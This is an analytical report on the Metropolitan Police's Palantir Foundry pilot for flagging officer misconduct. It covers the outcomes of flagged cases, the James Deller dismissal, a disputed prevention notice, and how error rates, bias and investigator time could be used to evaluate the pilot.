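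In the notice, the Met asked for software to support "a broad range of policing-specific use cases" and did not mention staff monitoring. But Khan's spokesperson had said the new process would choose the long-term provider of the pilot's capability, so the winner will probably take over the monitoring too. The Metropolitan Police's *Unified Operational Analytics* notice suggests a requirement for "full data provenance", meaning that the Met could trace every result back to the original records. This could help officers, or anyone else, contest a flag.

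The pilot's 12-month extension ends at about the time the new contract is due to start. If the competition is delayed, MOPAC will have to decide again whether to extend Palantir's contract or let the monitoring stop.

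## What became of the officers who were flagged

By early December 2026 the Met had publicly linked one dismissal to the April checks, that of James Deller, the head of its volunteer Special Constabulary. It does not appear to have published a result for anyone else it flagged that week. Some of the results would normally stay private anyway:

| Group | Where a result would appear | Public result by December 2026 |
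|---|---|---|
| Three officers under arrest | A criminal court, if prosecutors charge them | None found |
| Two suspended officers, and 12 accused of hiding Freemasonry | A misconduct hearing, normally in public | None found |
| 98 roster cases | A public hearing for gross misconduct, an internal meeting for misconduct | None found |
| 42 senior leaders with low attendance | An internal meeting | None found |
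| About 530 officers with prevention notices | Nowhere, because the notices are outside the disciplinary procedure | No known withdrawals; one officer disputes part of a notice |

The lack of results doesn't mean the cases have collapsed. At the Met's recent average of 371 days for a conduct matter, a case that began in the week of checks would finish around the end of April 2027. The Met may also have held hearings without mentioning Foundry's role, in which case nobody outside the force could connect them to the pilot.

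The Met has had several chances to give figures. In June it would say only that the pilot had produced "a number of cases" that Professional Standards was taking forward, Police Professional reported. In November Jukes gave The Observer an interview about misconduct. *Matt Jukes rejects rotten apples theory as 1,800 Met staff leave* (Carter, 2026), which was based on that interview, repeated the April numbers of arrests, suspensions and roster cases without giving the outcome of any of them.

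Jukes said more than 1,800 officers and staff had left since 2022 over misconduct, performance, vetting, probation or related problems, including people who resigned while under investigation. In April the Metropolitan Police had put the figure at more than 1,500 over three years. The difference of about 300 is close to what the Met's earlier rate of about 500 such departures a year would produce in seven months, which is about 290. The two totals may also cover slightly different periods. They therefore give no evidence that the pilot increased departures, though it is probably too early for any such effect to appear.

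### James Deller

Deller, a Special Chief Officer, led the volunteers who police London part-time with the same powers as regular officers. In July and August 2025 he used his police phone to photograph intimate images of a woman displayed on his personal phone. He then sent the copies to his personal phone and deleted them from the police one, according to Hits Radio.

The original images had arrived through WhatsApp's "view once" feature, which makes a picture disappear after the recipient opens it. WhatsApp also tries to block screenshots of these pictures, which is presumably why Deller photographed them with his work phone. It is unclear whether the woman knew he had made copies.

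The Met removed Deller in early October 2026 after an accelerated hearing. Commander Pete Stevens called his actions "an abuse of the trust put in him". Deller will go on the national barred list, so he cannot work or volunteer for the police again. He may have been one of the two officers the Met suspended in April, but the Met has not said so.

Hits Radio credits both lawful business monitoring and Foundry with uncovering the conduct, while Carter mentions only Foundry. Deller made the copies at least six weeks before Palantir's contract began, so Foundry cannot have recorded him doing it. Either the Met's monitoring software stored a trace at the time, or investigators later recovered the deleted pictures from the phone. The first is quite possible because the Met keeps its monitoring data for two years.

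Foundry's contribution was therefore probably in the search. According to Carter, Jukes told The Observer that technology was helping the Met to search "tens and tens of thousands" of phones and computers. Investigators could not open that many devices by hand, so a tool that picked out a few hundred to examine would be valuable. But a filter in the monitoring software might have done the same job, for example by listing phones used to take a photograph, send it to an outside number and then delete it. The Met could settle this by saying which system first produced Deller's name.

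The case supports the Met's argument for monitoring officers whom nobody has reported, but it also shows that monitoring a work phone can expose things from outside work. Nothing in the published account suggests that the Met was monitoring Deller's personal phone. Investigators learned about a private message on it because he had pointed a police camera at the screen. An officer who keeps work and personal devices entirely separate would avoid this, but one who forwards a family photograph or logs in to a personal account on a police laptop may not.

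The woman lost some privacy too. Investigators must have established what the pictures showed, so some of them probably saw images that she, or whoever sent them, had expected to disappear. The Met warns its staff not to expect privacy on its systems, but people who message them don't get that warning. This loss of privacy may well be acceptable when it helps catch someone like Deller, but it would be harder to accept if the Met searched thousands of innocent officers' phones for intimate pictures and had people check every possible match. Some of those matches would be legitimate, such as a detective's photographs of a victim's injuries.

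The Met has not said how many phones it searched, how many the software flagged, or how many of those contained nothing improper. One proven case isn't enough to work out these numbers, particularly as the Met could choose which cases to link publicly to its new technology.

### Other cases credited to the pilot

Jukes described the phone case mentioned earlier, in which analysis of a work phone and building access records confirmed an inappropriate relationship between colleagues. This might be the Deller case, since both involve improper images on a police phone. But they may be separate cases, because Jukes did not name anyone, and the public account of Deller's conduct doesn't identify the woman as a colleague or mention door records. Jukes did not report any disciplinary result.

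In November he added that the Met was finding people with inappropriate images on work phones, and people who communicated with colleagues or the public in "deeply inappropriate" ways. He gave no numbers. These examples came at least partly from device monitoring, and the Met does not appear to have publicly attributed a proven roster or attendance case to the pilot. Roster and attendance cases depend more on linked records, so their results would be more informative about Foundry than another phone case.

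### The birthday leave notice

One of the roughly 500 officers who received a prevention notice over the roster told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley of the news site The Nerve that at least part of the notice was a mistake. It concerned changes the officer had made to their own working days. The officer said they had booked one of those days as annual leave for their birthday, then cancelled the leave to sit a work-related exam.

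If this is accurate, the officer had given up a day off for work. A rule that flags officers who edit their own rosters would still flag the change, because the roster entry looks the same whether the officer sat an exam or stayed at home. Comparing the roster with door records might have made the officer look more suspicious, since an officer who sat the exam outside a Met building would not have appeared in them.

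The account has some weaknesses. The officer was anonymous and had an interest in disputing the notice. Colbert and Osborne-Crowley did not report seeing the notice or proof of the exam. The officer said the exam explained one of the days, so the others may have justified the notice. The Met may also forbid officers to change certain entries without a supervisor's approval, in which case the officer could have broken a rule for an innocent reason.

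On the other hand, the story is specific, the Met could easily have checked it, and it describes a mistake one would expect the software to make. Something like it probably happened to at least one officer. But it would be wrong to estimate an error rate from it, since the other recipients may have kept quiet because they were guilty, were afraid, or were never asked by a journalist.

A short check before the notice went out would have caught the error:

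1. See what kind of change the officer made. Cancelling leave benefits an officer only if they then don't work.
2. Look for an explanation in the officer's calendar or the list of exam candidates.
3. Ask the officer or their sergeant what happened that day.

If each check took 15 minutes, one investigator could check all 500 officers in 125 hours, or about 17 working days. Officers with several suspicious entries would take longer, but this is still little time to spend to avoid hundreds of potentially unfair warnings. Asking first might alert a few dishonest officers, but the notice alerts them anyway.

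The Met could still estimate how common such mistakes were by choosing 100 notices at random and checking them properly. If ten were unjustified, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 17%, or roughly 25 to 85 notices out of 500. The Met could then decide whether to review the rest.

### How to judge the pilot

An obvious measure is the share of flags that investigators or panels eventually uphold:

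**Share upheld = flags that end in a proven breach ÷ all flags with a final result**

The table compares what would happen if the Met upheld 80 of the 98 roster cases or only 20. It assumes, purely for illustration, that each case takes 40 hours of investigators' time and lasts the average 371 days.

| | 80 upheld | 20 upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Share upheld | 82% | 20% |
| Officers investigated without a proven breach | 18 | 78 |
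| Total time those officers spend under investigation | 18 years | 79 years |
| Investigators' hours per proven breach | 49 | 196 |

If 80 cases were upheld, the Met could fairly argue that the roster check found a real problem and that its staff chose sensible cases to pursue. If 20 were upheld, it would have put nearly four officers through an investigation for each one it found at fault. That might be justified in a search for rapists, but it is very hard to justify for false roster entries, which an investigator can usually check with a few questions.

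The seriousness of the outcomes also matters, because eighty dismissals for fraud would be a very different result from eighty conversations with a line manager. A failed case does not prove that the officer was innocent, since the evidence may have been too weak.

The 98 cases are also only some of those flagged. Staff had already divided about 598 roster cases into those worth assessing and those that would get only a notice, and they may have cleared others before the announcement. If the Met upheld 80 of the 98 (82%) but never tested the cases that got notices, it would have proven breaches in only 13% of the 598. The 82% would therefore measure the software and the human reviewers together. To judge the software alone, the Met would need to count everyone the software flagged.

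#### Cases the Met would have found anyway

Suppose the Met upholds 80 cases, but supervisors had already reported 30 of the officers. At most 50 of the cases would then be new discoveries. To count them, the Met could check whether Professional Standards held a complaint or other intelligence about each officer before the pilot flagged them.

Even this could overstate the pilot's effect, because some of the 50 might have come to light later anyway. A better test would be to run the roster check in half of the Met's local commands, chosen at random, and rely on ordinary methods in the other half. After six months, the Met could compare the number of proven breaches in each half.

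Deterrence would complicate the comparison, because a check that stops officers from falsifying their rosters will also find fewer breaches. The Met should therefore also track how often people change entries after a shift. The 7,000 anomalies that Jukes reported could serve as a baseline if the Met separated clerical errors from manipulation.

#### Wrong flags and missed cases

Wrong flags can outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example of 46,000 people. The Met would therefore need to count everyone reviewers cleared at any stage, including those who never knew the software had flagged them.

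The Met would also need to look for officers the rule missed. It could check by hand the rosters of a random sample of unflagged officers. If it found many false entries, the rule would be missing a lot, even if all its flags were right.

#### Differences between groups

The Met should publish how often the software flags people and how many of those flags the Met upholds, broken down by sex, ethnicity and disability. A rule that flags disabled officers twice as often as other officers, and is wrong about them more often, would treat them unfairly even if its overall record looked good.

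The 98 cases are too few to settle this. Suppose 20 of them involved officers from ethnic minorities and the Met upheld 12 of those (60%), compared with 62 of the other 78 (79%). Even a gap that large could fairly easily arise by chance. Reviewing the 500 notices too would give a much clearer answer. But comparing the shares upheld would miss any bias among the investigators and panels who decide the cases, so someone should review a sample without knowing who the officers are.

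#### Investigators' time

The Met would need to record the hours investigators spend on wrong flags as well as on proven cases. An investigator who spends a week on someone's office attendance has less time for a report of domestic abuse by an officer. The Met could compare the hours per proven breach for the pilot with those for reports from colleagues, as long as the cases were of similar seriousness.

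### Whether anyone has evaluated it

The Met said it intended to evaluate the pilot, and Jukes wrote that one purpose of the second three months was to "evaluate performance, usability, and operational benefit". But Computer Weekly found that the Met's impact assessment still listed no planned performance tests at the end of March. In June, Jukes said the pilot "has delivered", and supported this with examples of the wrongdoing it had found rather than an error rate or a comparison with ordinary methods.

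The Met does not appear to have published an evaluation since then, though it may have completed one internally or given one to MOPAC. In May, Open Council Network's AI-generated summary of an Assembly meeting recorded questions about privacy and algorithmic bias, and assurances about safeguards, but no case results. The Assembly's police committee later arranged to question the Deputy Mayor on how the Met handles misconduct, according to the London Assembly's *Managing officer misconduct in the Met* (2026). Jaffer's report of the December hearing with Palantir's Louis Mosley contains no case results either.

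Dr Gillian Fairfield's review found that the Met's reforms in general "may demonstrate commitment and implementation" but do not by themselves prove that the force has improved, according to *November 2026* (StopWatch UK, 2026). The number of officers flagged in April does not by itself prove improvement either, because it mostly reflects how much the Met searched and where it set its thresholds.

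The Met should have better evidence before it commits to a long-term system. If the April cases take the average time, most will end after the Met invites bids in January but before the new contract is due to start in July 2027. MOPAC could require the results, including which flags were wrong, before it approves the winning bidder.
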